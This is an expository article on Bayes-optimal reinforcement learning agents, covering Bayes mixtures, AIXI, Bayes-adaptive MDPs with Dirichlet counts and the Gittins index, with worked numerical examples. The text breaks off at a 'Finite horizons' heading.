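# Bayes-optimal agents for general classes of environments

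## Environments, Bayes mixtures and the Bayes-optimal policy

A Bayes-optimal agent does not know which environment it is in, so it assigns a probability to each of a set of candidate environments and takes the actions with the highest expected reward under their probability-weighted average. This approach combines decision theory, which is used to choose the best action given the probabilities of outcomes, with Bayesian statistics, which is used to assign those probabilities and update them on evidence. The setting comes from reinforcement learning, the study of agents that learn by trial and error from a numerical reward.

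The best-known agent of this kind is AIXI, which the computer scientist Marcus Hutter introduced in 2000 as a mathematical model of general intelligence. AIXI's candidates are, roughly, all the environments that a computer program could simulate. The same method works just as well with smaller sets, such as those for a gambler choosing between two slot machines or a robot that knows its building has one of forty floor plans. The choice of set affects how much the agent can be relied on to learn and how much computation its decisions take.

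### The interaction loop

At each time step t, the agent takes an action aₜ and the environment returns a percept eₜ = (oₜ, rₜ), which consists of an observation oₜ and a reward rₜ between 0 and 1. The history h = a₁e₁a₂e₂… is the sequence of all actions and percepts so far. A policy π assigns each history a probability distribution π(a | h) over the next action. An environment ν assigns each history and action a probability distribution ν(e | ha) over the next percept. This distribution may depend on the whole history, so locking a door at step 3 can still affect the percepts at step 3,000. The letter μ stands for the true environment, the one that produces the percepts.

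*Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (Leike, 2016) assumes that the sets of actions and percepts are finite and that rewards are bounded. Together with the discounting described below, these assumptions guarantee that every environment has a deterministic optimal policy. Rewards can be restricted to the range from 0 to 1, since shifting and rescaling bounded rewards doesn't change the ranking of policies. A more substantial assumption is that the agent is separate from its environment and interacts with it only through actions and percepts. This is accurate for a chess program but doubtful for a robot whose own processor is part of the world it acts on. The theory of agents that are part of their environment is much less developed.

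### Discounting and value

An endless sum of rewards may be infinite, so the agent gives the reward at step k a weight γₖ, with weights that add up to a finite total. Write Γₜ for the weight that remains from step t onward, γₜ + γₜ₊₁ + …. The value of a policy π in an environment ν after history h is then

V(π, ν | h) = (1/Γₜ) · E[γₜrₜ + γₜ₊₁rₜ₊₁ + … | h],

where the expectation runs over the futures that π and ν produce together. Dividing by Γₜ keeps the value between 0 and 1 at every age of the agent. The optimal value V∗(ν | h) is the highest value that any policy reaches in ν after h. When h is empty, the notation drops it.

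The usual choice is geometric discounting, γₖ = γᵏ for some fixed γ below 1. The next reward then has weight 1−γ in the value, and all later rewards together have weight γ. The effective horizon measures how far ahead the agent looks. It is the smallest number of steps after which at most a fraction ε of the current remaining weight is left. For γ = 0.9 and ε = 0.01, it is 44 steps at every time step. Under the weights γₖ = 1/k², it is about 99 times the current time step, so the agent looks further ahead over time. Leike shows that cutting off all rewards beyond the effective horizon changes a value by at most ε, so finite planning is a reasonable approximation to infinite planning. Whether the horizon stays bounded or grows matters a great deal for learning.

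In this scheme, the reward at step k has weight γₖ whether the agent considers it from step 1 or from step k−1. Preferences between future rewards therefore never reverse just because time has passed, and a plan that is optimal at the start remains optimal as the agent carries it out.

### Kinds of environment

The definition of an environment above is about as general as possible. The survey *Reinforcement Learning in the Real World* (2026) notes that most reinforcement learning methods assume more structure. Four kinds of structure are common.

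A *bandit* has no observations, and its reward depends only on the current action. The name comes from the slot machine, or one-armed bandit. Each action corresponds to an arm with its own fixed distribution of payouts.

In a *Markov decision process* (MDP), the next percept depends only on the last observation and the current action. The observation is called a state because it contains all the relevant information about the past. A bandit is an MDP with a single state.

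An MDP is *ergodic* if some policy visits every state infinitely often with probability 1. Hutter uses this definition in *Self-Optimizing and Pareto-Optimal Policies in General Environments based on Bayes-Mixtures* and notes that many authors require more. Leike, for instance, calls an MDP ergodic only if every policy gets from any state to any other in finite expected time. An MDP with two rooms joined by a door that the agent can leave shut forever is ergodic in Hutter's sense but not in Leike's. We use Hutter's definition from here on. It rules out traps, which are low-reward situations that the agent can never escape, because the agent can always get from any state to any other.

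A *partially observable MDP* (POMDP) has a hidden state that evolves as in an MDP, while the agent receives only percepts that depend on that state. How restrictive this definition is depends almost entirely on how many hidden states it allows. If it allows infinitely many, every environment is a POMDP, because the histories can serve as states.

### The class, the prior and the mixture

If the agent knew μ, it would only need to plan, and Hutter (2007) observes in *Universal Algorithmic Intelligence* that sequential decision theory formally solves that problem. Suppose instead that the agent knows only that μ belongs to a finite or countable class M of environments. A policy that does well in one environment in M may do badly in another, and "do well in all of them" is not yet a well-posed goal. Leike deliberately states the general problem in this vague form, leaving open how to trade reward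 in one environment against reward in another.

The Bayesian answer is to let a prior decide. The prior w gives each ν in M a positive weight w(ν), and the weights add up to 1. The Bayes mixture ξ is the weighted average of the members:

ξ(e₁…eₜ | a₁…aₜ) = Σ_ν w(ν) · ν(e₁…eₜ | a₁…aₜ).

The mixture ξ is itself an environment in the sense defined above, so the agent can replace the many possible environments with this one known environment and apply the theory of planning to it. For classes with a continuous parameter, such as all bandits with arbitrary payout probabilities, an integral replaces the sum. Hutter expects most of his results for countable classes to carry over to these classes under mild conditions.

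Learning happens inside the mixture. After the agent takes action a and receives percept e, Bayes' rule turns the old weights into new ones:

w(ν | hae) = w(ν | h) · ν(e | ha) / ξ(e | ha).

An environment gains weight if it assigned the percept a higher probability than the mixture did, and loses weight if it assigned a lower one. A deterministic environment's weight drops to zero after one wrong prediction. The updated weights are the posterior, which determines the mixture's next prediction, ξ(e | ha) = Σ_ν w(ν | h) ν(e | ha).

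*Universal Reinforcement Learning Algorithms*, by Aslanides, Leike and Hutter, illustrates the update rule with a small class of environments. The agent moves about a square grid whose layout it knows. One tile hides a dispenser that gives reward with a known probability θ, but the agent does not know which tile, so a grid of side N gives a class of N² environments. Suppose N = 6, the prior weights are all 1/36, and θ = 0.75. If the agent stands on a tile once and gets nothing, the weight of "the dispenser is here" falls from 1/36 to 1/141, and the weight of each other tile rises from 1/36 to about 1/35. The failed visit is strong evidence against that tile but does not rule it out. The class has to be chosen with some care, because letting every tile be either of two types would give 2³⁶ environments on the 6-by-6 grid alone, about 70 billion, each needing an update at every step.

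### The Bayes-optimal policy

A Bayes-optimal policy, written π_ξ, is a policy that attains the optimal value in the mixture. Written out in full, that value is an alternation of maxima and averages:

V∗(ξ | h) = (1/Γₜ) · lim_{m→∞} max_{aₜ} Σ_{eₜ} … max_{aₘ} Σ_{eₘ} (γₜrₜ + … + γₘrₘ) · ξ(eₜ…eₘ | h, aₜ…aₘ).

This is the expectimax formula, which is easiest to read from the inside out. For every possible future up to step m, it multiplies the discounted reward by the probability that ξ assigns to the percepts. It then averages over the last percept, chooses the last action that maximizes this average, averages over the percept before that, and so on back to the present. The action that attains the outermost maximum is the one to take now. The averages and maxima alternate in this order because the agent picks each action knowing the percepts that precede it but not those that follow.

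With geometric discounting the formula collapses into a one-step recursion,

V∗(ξ | h) = max_a Σ_e ξ(e | ha) · [(1−γ) r + γ V∗(ξ | hae)].

The term V∗(ξ | hae) is the value after the agent has seen e and updated its beliefs. Expectimax therefore accounts for both the reward from an action and the usefulness of the information it provides, without a separate exploration bonus. A Bayes-optimal agent explores exactly to the extent that it expects exploration to increase its discounted reward.

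### A lever of unknown worth

In a small example of this calculation, the agent can either take a safe action, which always gives reward 0.5, or pull a lever, which always gives reward 1 in environment ν₁ and reward 0 in environment ν₂. The class is {ν₁, ν₂}, the prior weight of ν₁ is p, and discounting is geometric.

Suppose the agent pulls first. With probability p it receives 1. Only ν₁ predicts that, so the posterior weight of ν₁ jumps to 1, the agent goes on pulling, and the value of this branch is 1. With probability 1−p it receives 0, concludes that it is in ν₂ and plays safe from then on. This branch is worth nothing in the first step and 1/2 in all later ones, which comes to γ/2. Pulling first is therefore worth

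p + (1−p)γ/2.

Now suppose that it plays safe first. Both environments predict a reward of 0.5 with certainty, so the percept leaves the weights where they were, and the agent faces the same choice again one step later. Waiting cannot pay. If pulling is worth more than 1/2, a delay only postpones the gain, and if it is worth less, the agent should never pull. So the comparison is between the expression above and 1/2, and the agent pulls only if

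p > (1−γ)/(2−γ).

At γ = 0.9 the threshold is 1/11, so an agent with p = 0.1 pulls the lever. Its expected reward from the first pull is only 0.1, against a certain 0.5 for not pulling, but the chance of a lasting gain outweighs the loss on one step. An agent that cares only about the next reward (γ = 0) needs p above 1/2, while at γ = 0.99 the threshold is 1/101. The threshold is positive for every γ below 1, and an agent that starts below it never pulls the lever, so it never learns what the lever pays, even if it pays 1.

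The example also shows that a mixture can be a different kind of environment from its components. Both ν₁ and ν₂ are memoryless bandits, but in ξ the probability that a pull gives a reward is p before the first pull and either 0 or 1 after it, so it depends on the history. Hutter notes that, in general, a mixture of MDPs is not an MDP and the Bayes-optimal policy is not a fixed rule from observations to actions. Adding the posterior to the state restores the Markov property, and much of practical Bayesian planning builds on this augmented state.

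### Values in the mixture

The expression p + (1−p)γ/2 is a weighted sum. The policy "pull once, then act on the result" has value 1 in ν₁ and γ/2 in ν₂, and its value in ξ weights these two numbers by p and 1−p. The same holds for every class, policy and history:

V(π, ξ | h) = Σ_ν w(ν | h) · V(π, ν | h).

This follows because, for a fixed policy, the probability of any future in ξ is the posterior-weighted sum of its probabilities in the members, and expected value is linear in those probabilities.

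For the optimal value only an inequality holds:

V∗(ξ | h) ≤ Σ_ν w(ν | h) · V∗(ν | h).

This follows from the linear rule. The value of π_ξ in ξ is the weighted sum of its values in the members ν, and its value in each ν is at most that of the policy that is optimal there. The right-hand side allows a different policy for each ν, while the left-hand side requires a single policy for all of them. Hutter summarizes the result as "a mixture can never increase performance". The optimal value is a convex function of the environment because it is the maximum of a family of linear functions.

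We can compute the gap in this inequality for the lever example. The optimal values are 1 in ν₁ and 1/2 in ν₂, so an agent that learned the true environment before its first move would expect (1+p)/2. At p = 1/2 and γ = 0.9 that is 0.75, against 0.725 for the Bayes-optimal agent. The difference of 0.025 is the expected loss from the one pull needed to identify the environment. As p varies with γ fixed, V∗(ξ) stays at 1/2 up to p = 1/11 and then rises linearly to 1. The gap is largest at p = 1/11, where it is 1/22 and pulling the lever has the same expected value as leaving it alone.

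The agent expects a value of V∗(ξ), but the value it actually receives on average is V(π_ξ, μ), the value of its policy in the true environment μ. With p = 0.05 and γ = 0.9, it plays safe and expects 1/2. If the true environment is ν₁, it also receives 1/2, so its forecast is accurate even though its policy obtains only half of the available value. The central problem of the theory is how far V(π_ξ, μ) can stay below V∗(μ), and for which classes the gap closes with time.

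### AIXI and the order of classes

AIXI is the Bayes-optimal agent for one particular class and prior. The class contains all lower semicomputable environments, those whose probabilities a program can approximate from below, even if it never indicates how close the approximation is. The weight of ν is 2^(−K(ν)), where K(ν), its Kolmogorov complexity, is the length in bits of the shortest program that computes ν on a chosen universal Turing machine. Simple environments therefore start with most of the weight. (The weights may sum to less than 1, and some environments in the class may "end" with positive probability instead of returning a percept, but neither affects the definitions above.) The argument for using such a wide class is that the assumption μ ∈ M becomes very weak. Leike notes that current physical theory gives no sign that the universe is incomputable. However, the prior depends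 on the choice of universal machine, which is left open, so "AIXI" names a family of agents.

Some classes do not fit into a single order from narrow to wide. A finite class may contain two bandits, as in the lever example, or a bandit and a program with unlimited memory. *Optimistic Agents are Asymptotically Optimal* (2012) studies finite and compact classes and restricts only the size of the class, not the environments in it. The class of value-stable environments, roughly those in which an agent can recover from past mistakes while losing only limited reward, does not fit the order either. *Asymptotic Learnability of Reinforcement Problems with Arbitrary Dependence* shows that this class contains every finite ergodic MDP and a bandit with infinitely many arms that no finite POMDP can model.

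The remaining classes nest, each inside the next, provided that state spaces are finite and transition probabilities are computable numbers:

1. bandits
2. ergodic MDPs
3. all MDPs, including those with traps
4. POMDPs
5. computable environments
6. lower semicomputable environments, the class of AIXI

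## Belief states and Bayes-adaptive Markov decision processes

Adding the posterior to the state turns an MDP with unknown transition probabilities into a larger MDP whose transition probabilities the agent knows.

### From an unknown MDP to a known one

Suppose the agent knows the set S of states, the set A of actions and the reward R(s, a, s′) for every transition, but not the transition probabilities. Let θ be a candidate set of these probabilities, where θ(s′ | s, a) is the probability of moving from s to s′ under action a. A belief b is a probability distribution over the candidates, and after some experience it is the posterior. The belief state is the pair (s, b) of physical state and belief, which much of the literature calls a hyperstate.

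When the agent takes action a in belief state (s, b), the environment moves to a new state s′. From the agent's point of view, this has probability P(s′ | s, b, a), the average of θ(s′ | s, a) over the belief b. Bayes' rule then updates b to a new belief b′, and s, a, s′ and b determine b′ exactly. The probabilities of the next belief state therefore depend only on the current belief state and the action, so the belief states form an MDP, usually called the Bayes-adaptive MDP.

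The standard equation for optimal values in an MDP, the Bellman equation, then applies. In the form that *Reinforcement Learning* (2024) gives for arbitrary beliefs, adapted to the notation here, it is

V∗(s, b) = max_a Σ_{s′} P(s′ | s, b, a) · [(1−γ) R(s, a, s′) + γ V∗(s′, b′)].

The equation for a known MDP is the same without b and b′. The lever problem has a single physical state, so its belief state is the number p.

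### Counting transitions

A belief over all possible transition probabilities is a function on a continuous space, which is awkward to store and update. The Dirichlet distribution reduces it to a table of counts. For each state s and action a, the agent keeps one count φ(s, a, s′) for every possible next state s′. The density of its belief about that row of probabilities is proportional to the product of θ(s′ | s, a)^(φ(s, a, s′)−1) over all s′. The agent then works as follows:

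1. It starts from positive prior counts. A count of 1 everywhere makes all possible rows equally likely, and larger counts make the agent more confident, as if it had already seen that many transitions.
2. It predicts the next state s′ with probability φ(s, a, s′) divided by the sum of the counts in the row.
3. It acts and observes the next state.
4. It adds 1 to the count for the transition that occurred and leaves all other counts alone.

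These steps carry out Bayes' rule exactly, assuming that the rows are independent, so that experience with one action reveals nothing about another. Yousefi and Dougherty (2014), in *A comparison study of optimal and suboptimal intervention policies*, apply the method to the control of gene networks. They acknowledge that the rows may not be independent in a large class of problems, but find the analysis overwhelmingly complicated without this assumption.

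### A machine with two settings

A machine is either running or stopped, and it is running now. At each step the agent chooses the old setting or the new one, and it receives reward 1 if the machine is running after the step and 0 otherwise. The agent knows fairly well how a running machine behaves under the old setting, where its counts for "running" and "stopped" after the step are (11, 10). Under the new setting, these counts are (1, 1). When the machine is stopped, the counts are (1, 1) under either setting.

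With one step left, the agent should choose the old setting, because 11/21 ≈ 0.524 is more than 1/2. With two steps left, it has to consider the belief state after the first step:

| First setting | Machine after step 1 | Probability | New counts for that setting | Best chance of running after step 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| old | running | 11/21 | (12, 10) | 12/22, old setting |
| old | stopped | 10/21 | (11, 11) | 1/2, either setting |
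| new | running | 1/2 | (2, 1) | 2/3, new setting |
| new | stopped | 1/2 | (1, 2) | 1/2, either setting |

If the agent starts with the old setting, its expected second reward is (11/21)(12/22) + (10/21)(1/2) = 11/21. If it starts with the new setting, the expected second reward is (1/2)(2/3) + (1/2)(1/2) = 7/12. With the second reward discounted by γ, the two totals are

old first: 11/21 + (11/21)γ,
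new first: 1/2 + (7/12)γ.

The new setting is the better first choice whenever γ is above 0.4. At γ = 0.9, its value is 1.025, compared with 0.995 for the old setting. This is because one success raises the estimate for the new setting from 1/2 to 2/3, but raises the estimate for the old setting only from 0.524 to 0.545. The agent gives up 1/42 in expected reward on the first step for a chance to discover that the new setting is better.

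### How fast the belief states multiply

The table has four rows because two actions can each lead to two states. After t steps there are (|A|·|S|)^t possible futures. The survey *Bayesian Reinforcement Learning* (2016) gives the number of reachable belief states as |S|^t, but this leaves out the choice of action.

But many futures lead to the same counts. Two steps from now, "stay running under old, then under new" and "stay running under new, then under old" end in the same belief state, so the machine has 16 futures but 15 belief states. After 10 steps it has 1,048,576 futures but only 4,625 belief states, and after 20 steps it has about 1.1 trillion futures but only 128,094 belief states. For a fixed number of states and actions, the number of distinct belief states grows polynomially with the horizon, not exponentially.

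The power increases with the number of counts, |S|²·|A|, which limits how much this helps. The machine has 8 counts, but an MDP with ten states and four actions has 400, and over short horizons few of its futures share the same counts. Without a limit on the horizon, the set of belief states is infinite. *Model-Based Bayesian Reinforcement Learning in Large Structured Domains* (2012) points out that an exact solution is still possible for a finite horizon and a given starting state and counts. In practice this works only for small problems, and larger ones need approximate planning.

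### From adaptive control to reinforcement learning

Treating knowledge as part of the state is an older idea than reinforcement learning. Bellman and Kalaba (1959), in *Dynamic Programming and Adaptive Processes*, distinguished three levels of decision problem, in which the effects of decisions are certain, random with known probabilities, or random with fixed but unknown probabilities. For the third level, they defined a state with two parts, the physical state and an "information pattern", the current estimate of the unknown distribution. They then gave a recursion that expresses the best expected result with N stages left in terms of the best result with N−1 stages left and an updated information pattern.

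They saw that this recursion was hard to use because its solution is a function of another function, so they assumed that only a few parameters of the distribution are unknown. In their example, a controller tries to keep a number close to zero while random shocks, each either 0 or 1, push it upward with unknown probability. Once the prior is fixed, the posterior depends only on how many ones and zeros have occurred, so the number's current value and the two counts describe the whole state. The Dirichlet table extends this approach to many states and actions.

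The Soviet control theorist Alexander Feldbaum developed a closely related theory, dual control, in 1960. It is called "dual" because a control signal both steers the system and tests how it responds. Feldbaum showed that dynamic programming, the method behind Bellman's recursion, gives the optimal balance between these two purposes in principle, though often not in practice. Reinforcement learning researchers call the same conflict the trade-off between exploration and exploitation.

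Bellman and Kalaba's recursion covers a finite number of stages. According to Yousefi and Dougherty, Martin extended the theory in 1967 to discounted costs over an infinite future. He showed that a minimum expected cost exists and that the equation for belief states has exactly one bounded solution. A planner can approximate this solution by starting from any bounded guess and applying the equation repeatedly, since each application multiplies the largest error by at most γ.

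Duff and Barto brought this work into reinforcement learning in 1996 with *Local Bandit Approximation for Optimal Learning Problems*. They credited Bellman and Kalaba with solving the exploration problem in principle, and turned to the remaining difficulty, the number of belief states. *Bayesian Reinforcement Learning* traces the name and standard form of the Bayes-adaptive MDP to Duff's 2002 thesis, although the underlying equation had been known for more than forty years by then.

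### The posterior in place of the history

The Bayes-adaptive MDP and the mixture agent are the same agent in different notation, provided that every environment in M is an MDP. Let s be the last observation in the history h and let b be the posterior w(· | h). With geometric discounting,

V∗(ξ | h) = V∗(s, b).

The recursion for the mixture uses h only to compute the posterior-weighted average of the predictions ν(e | ha) and the updated posterior. In an MDP, ν(e | ha) depends on h only through s, so both quantities depend on h only through s and b. Two histories that end in the same state with the same posterior therefore have the same optimal value and the same optimal actions. The belief state is thus a sufficient statistic for the history. Under other discount schemes, the agent's horizon may change over time, so the state must also include the time step.

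A mixture of MDPs is not itself an MDP over the physical states, as the machine example shows. While the machine is running, the chance that it keeps running under the new setting is 1/2 at first and 2/3 after one success, although the physical state is the same both times. The Bayes-optimal policy is a fixed rule over belief states, which assigns an action to each pair of physical state and posterior.

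A Dirichlet prior covers a continuum of MDPs and gives each one probability zero, whereas the definition of M gives every member positive weight. This difference does not affect planning, which uses only the mixture's predictions, but it matters for theorems whose bounds depend on the weight of the true environment.

The agent needs less memory because of the Markov structure, not because of Bayes' rule. If the rewards are known, the probability of a sequence of transitions under any MDP depends only on how often each transition occurred. The current state and the counts are therefore sufficient for any prior over MDPs, and using a Dirichlet prior only makes the predictions easy to calculate.

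For environments with more memory, the posterior is not enough. For example, a class might contain only one environment, in which a door stays locked forever if the agent locks it at step 3. The posterior weight of this environment is always 1, but the future depends on what the agent did at step 3. In general, the belief state must also account for whatever the environments store about the past. If M consists of POMDPs, the belief state is a joint distribution over the hidden state and the unknown parameters. If percepts can depend arbitrarily on the history, the physical state is the whole history. The posterior is then redundant because it is a function of the history, and the belief state does not compress the history. The belief-state equation still holds, but it is only the expectimax recursion in a different notation, and no state occurs twice.

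### Bayesian methods that are not Bayes-optimal

A Bayes-optimal agent plans by considering how its actions will change its own beliefs. An agent that doesn't do this can fail to be Bayes-optimal even if it keeps an exact posterior. Two well-known methods do not consider these changes in belief.

*Certainty-equivalent control* replaces the posterior with its average. At each step the agent computes the best policy for the MDP with the average transition probabilities, takes one action and updates its counts. Cozzolino, Gonzalez-Zubieta and Miller suggested this in 1965 and, as Duff and Barto report, recognized that the agent may never gather the information it needs to recognize a good policy that looked bad at the start. In the machine example, a certainty-equivalent agent always uses the setting with the higher average, so it begins with the old one for every value of γ. Suppose that the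 running machine keeps running with probability 0.6 under the old setting and 0.9 under the new one, and that a stopped machine restarts half of the time. The agent tries the new setting on the running machine only if the old setting's failures outnumber its successes at some point, prior counts included. The counts start at 11 successes and 10 failures, so the probability that this ever happens is (0.4/0.6)² = 4/9, and with probability 5/9 the agent uses the worse setting on the running machine forever.

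*Posterior sampling*, or Thompson sampling, draws one MDP at random from the posterior, follows its optimal policy for a while and then draws again. Malcolm Strens proposed it for MDPs in 2000. It explores because an uncertain action sometimes looks good in the sampled MDP, but how much it explores does not depend on the value of the information. On the running machine, the new setting is better in the sampled MDP with probability 10/21, regardless of γ and the number of steps left. With one step left, the agent cannot use what it learns from an experiment, but it still tries the new setting almost half of the time.

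In the lever problem with p = 0.05 and γ = 0.9, the Bayes-optimal agent never pulls the lever, because pulling it has value 0.4775 under the mixture and the safe action has value 0.5. The posterior sampling agent pulls the lever with probability 0.05 each time it samples an environment, so it eventually learns what reward the lever gives. Judged by the prior, it explores too much, but if the lever does give a reward of 1, it finds a reward that the Bayes-optimal agent never gets.

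## The Gittins index for bandits with independent arms

If the arms of a bandit are independent under the prior, the belief state is a list of posteriors, one for each arm, and pulling an arm changes only that arm's posterior. The number of possible lists still grows exponentially with the number of arms (Chakravorty and Mahajan, 2014, *Multi-Armed Bandits, Gittins Index, and Its Calculation*). An arm that either succeeds or fails has 5,151 possible pairs of success and failure counts after at most 100 pulls, so ten such arms, each pulled at most 100 times, have about 10³⁷ joint combinations.

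In the 1970s, the statistician John Gittins showed that the agent doesn't need the joint list. It can calculate one number for each arm, now called the Gittins index, from that arm's posterior alone, and the Bayes-optimal policy is to pull the arm with the highest index. Few people expected such a simple solution. In *The Gittins Index*, Scully and Terenin (2025) repeat a story in which a well-known scientist said the problem was not the kind that could be solved.

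### A ratio and a price

Take a single arm with posterior b. A stopping rule tells the agent when to quit the arm, using only the results so far, and it requires at least one pull. Let τ be the number of pulls before the agent quits. Weber, in *Multi-armed Bandits and the Gittins Index Theorem*, defines the index as the best ratio that any stopping rule achieves:

G(b) = max_τ E[r₁ + γr₂ + … + γ^(τ−1) r_τ] / E[1 + γ + … + γ^(τ−1)].

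The numerator is the expected discounted reward up to quitting, and the denominator is the expected discounted time. Quitting after one pull gives a ratio equal to the arm's mean, so the index is never below the mean. It exceeds the mean when the option to quit after bad results has value.

The index can also be defined by comparing the arm with a guaranteed reward. Suppose the agent's only alternative to the arm is a guaranteed reward of λ at every step. The index is the λ at which the agent is indifferent between pulling the arm first and taking the guaranteed reward. As in the lever example, the agent learns nothing from a guaranteed reward, so its only decision is when to quit the arm for good. Pulling first is worthwhile if some stopping rule makes the expected discounted sum of r − λ at least zero. The largest λ for which this is possible is the ratio above, so the two definitions agree.

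For the lever from the earlier example, the best rule is to pull once and then continue forever if the lever pays. The expected discounted reward is p/(1−γ) and the expected discounted time is p/(1−γ) + (1−p), so the index is

G = p / (1 − γ(1−p)).

At p = 1/11 and γ = 0.9 this equals 0.5, the value of the safe action. The expectimax calculation gave the same threshold.

### An arm with an unknown success rate

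A Bernoulli arm gives a reward of 1 with a fixed unknown probability and 0 otherwise. With a uniform prior, its expected reward is 0.5, but Weber's table for γ = 0.9 gives its index as 0.7029. The agent would therefore give up a sure reward of 0.70 at every step to try the arm.

We can approach this number with simple stopping rules. Quitting after one pull gives 0.5. Quitting at the first failure gives 0.677, because the probability of k successes in a row is 1/(k+1) and both sums have closed forms. Under the best rule, the agent quits when the arm's index falls below its starting value of 0.7029. According to the table, the agent should quit after a failure on the first pull (index 0.5001) or after one success and one failure (0.6346), but not after two successes and one failure (0.7072).

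The difference between the index and the mean shrinks as evidence accumulates. All the arms below have a mean of 0.5, and the counts include the prior counts of one success and one failure:

| Successes and failures | Index at γ = 0.9 |
|---|---|
| 1 and 1 | 0.7029 |
| 2 and 2 | 0.6346 |
| 4 and 4 | 0.5809 |
| 8 and 8 | 0.5454 |

The less familiar of two arms can therefore be the better choice even if its mean is lower. Weber compares two drugs with counts of (2, 3) and (6, 7). Their means are 0.4 and about 0.46, but their indices are 0.5163 and 0.5156, so the agent gives the next patient the drug with the lower estimated success rate.

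A less patient agent puts a lower value on information. At γ = 0.75, the index of the uniform arm is only 0.6211, a value that *Gittens Index* (2019) reproduces from Gittins's 1979 paper. *A Note on the Equivalence of Upper Confidence Bounds* (2019) shows that for Gaussian arms, the index approaches the γ-quantile of the posterior as γ approaches 1. At γ = 0.99, the index is therefore roughly the value that the arm's true mean has a 1% chance of exceeding.

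The index also differs from a calculation that looks only one step ahead. Scully and Terenin illustrate this with Pandora's box, a search problem in which the agent pays to open boxes and finally keeps one prize. Suppose the agent already has a prize of 10 and can open two boxes at a cost of 1 each. Box A holds 14 with probability 1/2, box B holds 18 with probability 1/5, and each is otherwise empty. If the agent could open only one box, A would be better, with an expected gain of 1 against 0.6 for B. The index of a box is the value of the prize in hand at which opening the box just breaks even. This is 12 for A and 13 for B, so the index favors opening B first. Opening B first, and then A if B is empty, has an expected value of 11.4, while the opposite order gives 11.3.

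### The index theorem

The theorem has three premises:

- *Independence*: the arms are independent under the prior, so the results of one arm carry no information about another.
- *Frozen arms*: only the arm that the agent pulls changes its state and pays a reward.
- *Geometric discounting*: the weights are γᵏ over an infinite future.

Under these assumptions, always pulling an arm with the highest index is Bayes-optimal. *On the Gittins Index for Multiarmed Bandits* (Weber, 1992) introduced one of the many proofs, which needs very little calculation. It uses an imaginary gambler who receives the rewards but must pay a charge for every pull.

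The index of a single arm is the highest charge per pull that a gambler would accept, with the right to quit at any time. If bad results push the index below the current charge, the gambler wants to quit, so the casino lowers the charge to the new index, which is just enough to keep the gambler playing. If good results raise the index, the charge stays the same. This *prevailing charge* is therefore the lowest index that the arm has had so far, and it never rises.

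**No policy makes an expected profit.** On a single arm played without interruption, the gambler can at best break even, because the casino always sets the charge at the break-even level or leaves it there. With several arms, the gambler can also pause one arm to play another, and all three premises are needed to show that pausing doesn't help. A paused arm is frozen, so its state is the same after the pause and its charge is still correct. Discounting is geometric, so a pause of d steps multiplies all of the arm's later rewards and charges by γᵈ. This has the same effect on the expected profit as quitting for good with probability 1 − γᵈ, and the gambler was already free to quit. The arms are independent, so timing the pause by the results of other arms is no better than timing it by coin tosses. Any policy's expected discounted reward is therefore at most its expected discounted charges.

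**Always playing the arm with the highest charge maximizes the total discounted charge.** Because the arms are independent and stay frozen when not played, each arm's sequence of charges depends only on its own results. The policy decides only how to merge the sequences. In Weber's example, one arm has charges 10, 10, 9, 5, 5, 3 and another has 20, 15, 7, 4, 2, 2. Taking the larger available charge each time gives 20, 15, 10, 10, 9, 7, 5, 5, 4, 3, 2, 2. Since neither sequence rises, this puts all the charges in descending order, so the largest charges get the largest discount weights.

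**The index policy breaks even**, meaning that its expected rewards equal its expected charges. While the agent pulls the arm with the highest index, the other arms' indices don't change, so the agent stays with that arm until that arm's index drops below the prevailing charge. This is exactly when a gambler who breaks even would be willing to quit.

Therefore, any policy's reward is at most the charges it pays. Those charges are at most the charges paid under the index policy, which equal the index policy's reward.

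The lever illustrates this accounting. At p = 1/2 and γ = 0.9, its index is 10/11, above the safe arm's 0.5, so the agent pulls it. If the lever pays, the charge stays at 10/11 forever. If it doesn't, the charge is 10/11 for one step, then 0.5 after the agent moves to the safe arm. The normalized charges in these two cases are 0.909 and 0.541. Their average is 0.725, which equals the value of the Bayes-optimal policy found earlier.

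### Computing the index

Edwards (2019), in *Practical Calculation of Gittins Indices for Multi-armed Bandits*, argues that people have avoided the index because they wrongly believe it is hard to compute. His method guesses a value λ for the index, works backward from a distant step to find whether the agent would pull the arm when the alternative gives a reward of λ, and then halves the interval that contains the index. An interval of length 1 needs 14 halvings to reach an accuracy of 0.0001. If the method looks 200 pulls ahead, each backward calculation involves 20,301 states of a Bernoulli arm. Edwards computed the index for all 5,151 records of up to 100 pulls in just over four minutes, without parallel processing. Small errors in the index do little harm because they change the agent's choice only between arms with nearly equal indices.

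For an arm with a finite number m of states, Chakravorty and Mahajan compare several exact algorithms for computing the index. An early one takes about m⁴/3 arithmetic operations and a later one about 2m³/3, so the later one is about 500 times faster for an arm with a thousand states. Scully and Terenin consider the finite case well understood but say that arms with infinitely many states are still a challenge.

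Gaussian rewards are an exception to this difficulty, because adding a constant to the posterior mean adds the same constant to the index. *Efficient Cost-Aware LLM Evaluation via Bayesian Bandit Gittins Indices* (2026) uses this property to evaluate large language models, where every pull costs money. The index is the posterior mean minus a number that depends on the stage of testing but not on the mean. The method calculates a table of these numbers in advance with the fast Fourier transform and looks them up during the evaluation. Arms with the same cost, prior variance, noise and horizon share one table.

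### Correlated arms and switching costs

The index policy can be suboptimal when the arms are not independent. Suppose one of two arms pays 1 on every pull, the other always pays 0, and each is equally likely to be the good one. A third arm always pays 0.92. At γ = 0.9, each of the first two arms taken alone has an index of 10/11, or about 0.909, so the index policy pulls the third arm forever. But a single pull of either uncertain arm reveals which one is good. Pulling one and then staying with the good one is worth as much as a sure (1/2)(1) + (1/2)(0.9) = 0.95 per pull. The proof fails because a gambler can now make a profit by switching to the other arm if the first pays 0, then paying a charge of 10/11 per pull for a certain reward of 1.

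Switching costs violate a different assumption, that the reward depends only on the current state of the arm being played and not on earlier plays. Chakravorty and Mahajan list this assumption among the features that make the simple solution possible. Suppose the agent is on a safe arm that pays 0.9, and the lever pays with probability 1/2. Without switching costs, trying the lever is worth 0.905, so the index policy tries it. If every change of arm costs 0.1, switching to the lever and possibly back reduces this value by 0.0145, to 0.8905, so the agent should stay on the safe arm.

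Subtracting the cost from the arm's index works in this case but not in general. Trying an arm can add one switch or two, depending on what the agent would do otherwise, which depends on the other arms. A number calculated from one arm alone cannot account for this.

### Finite horizons

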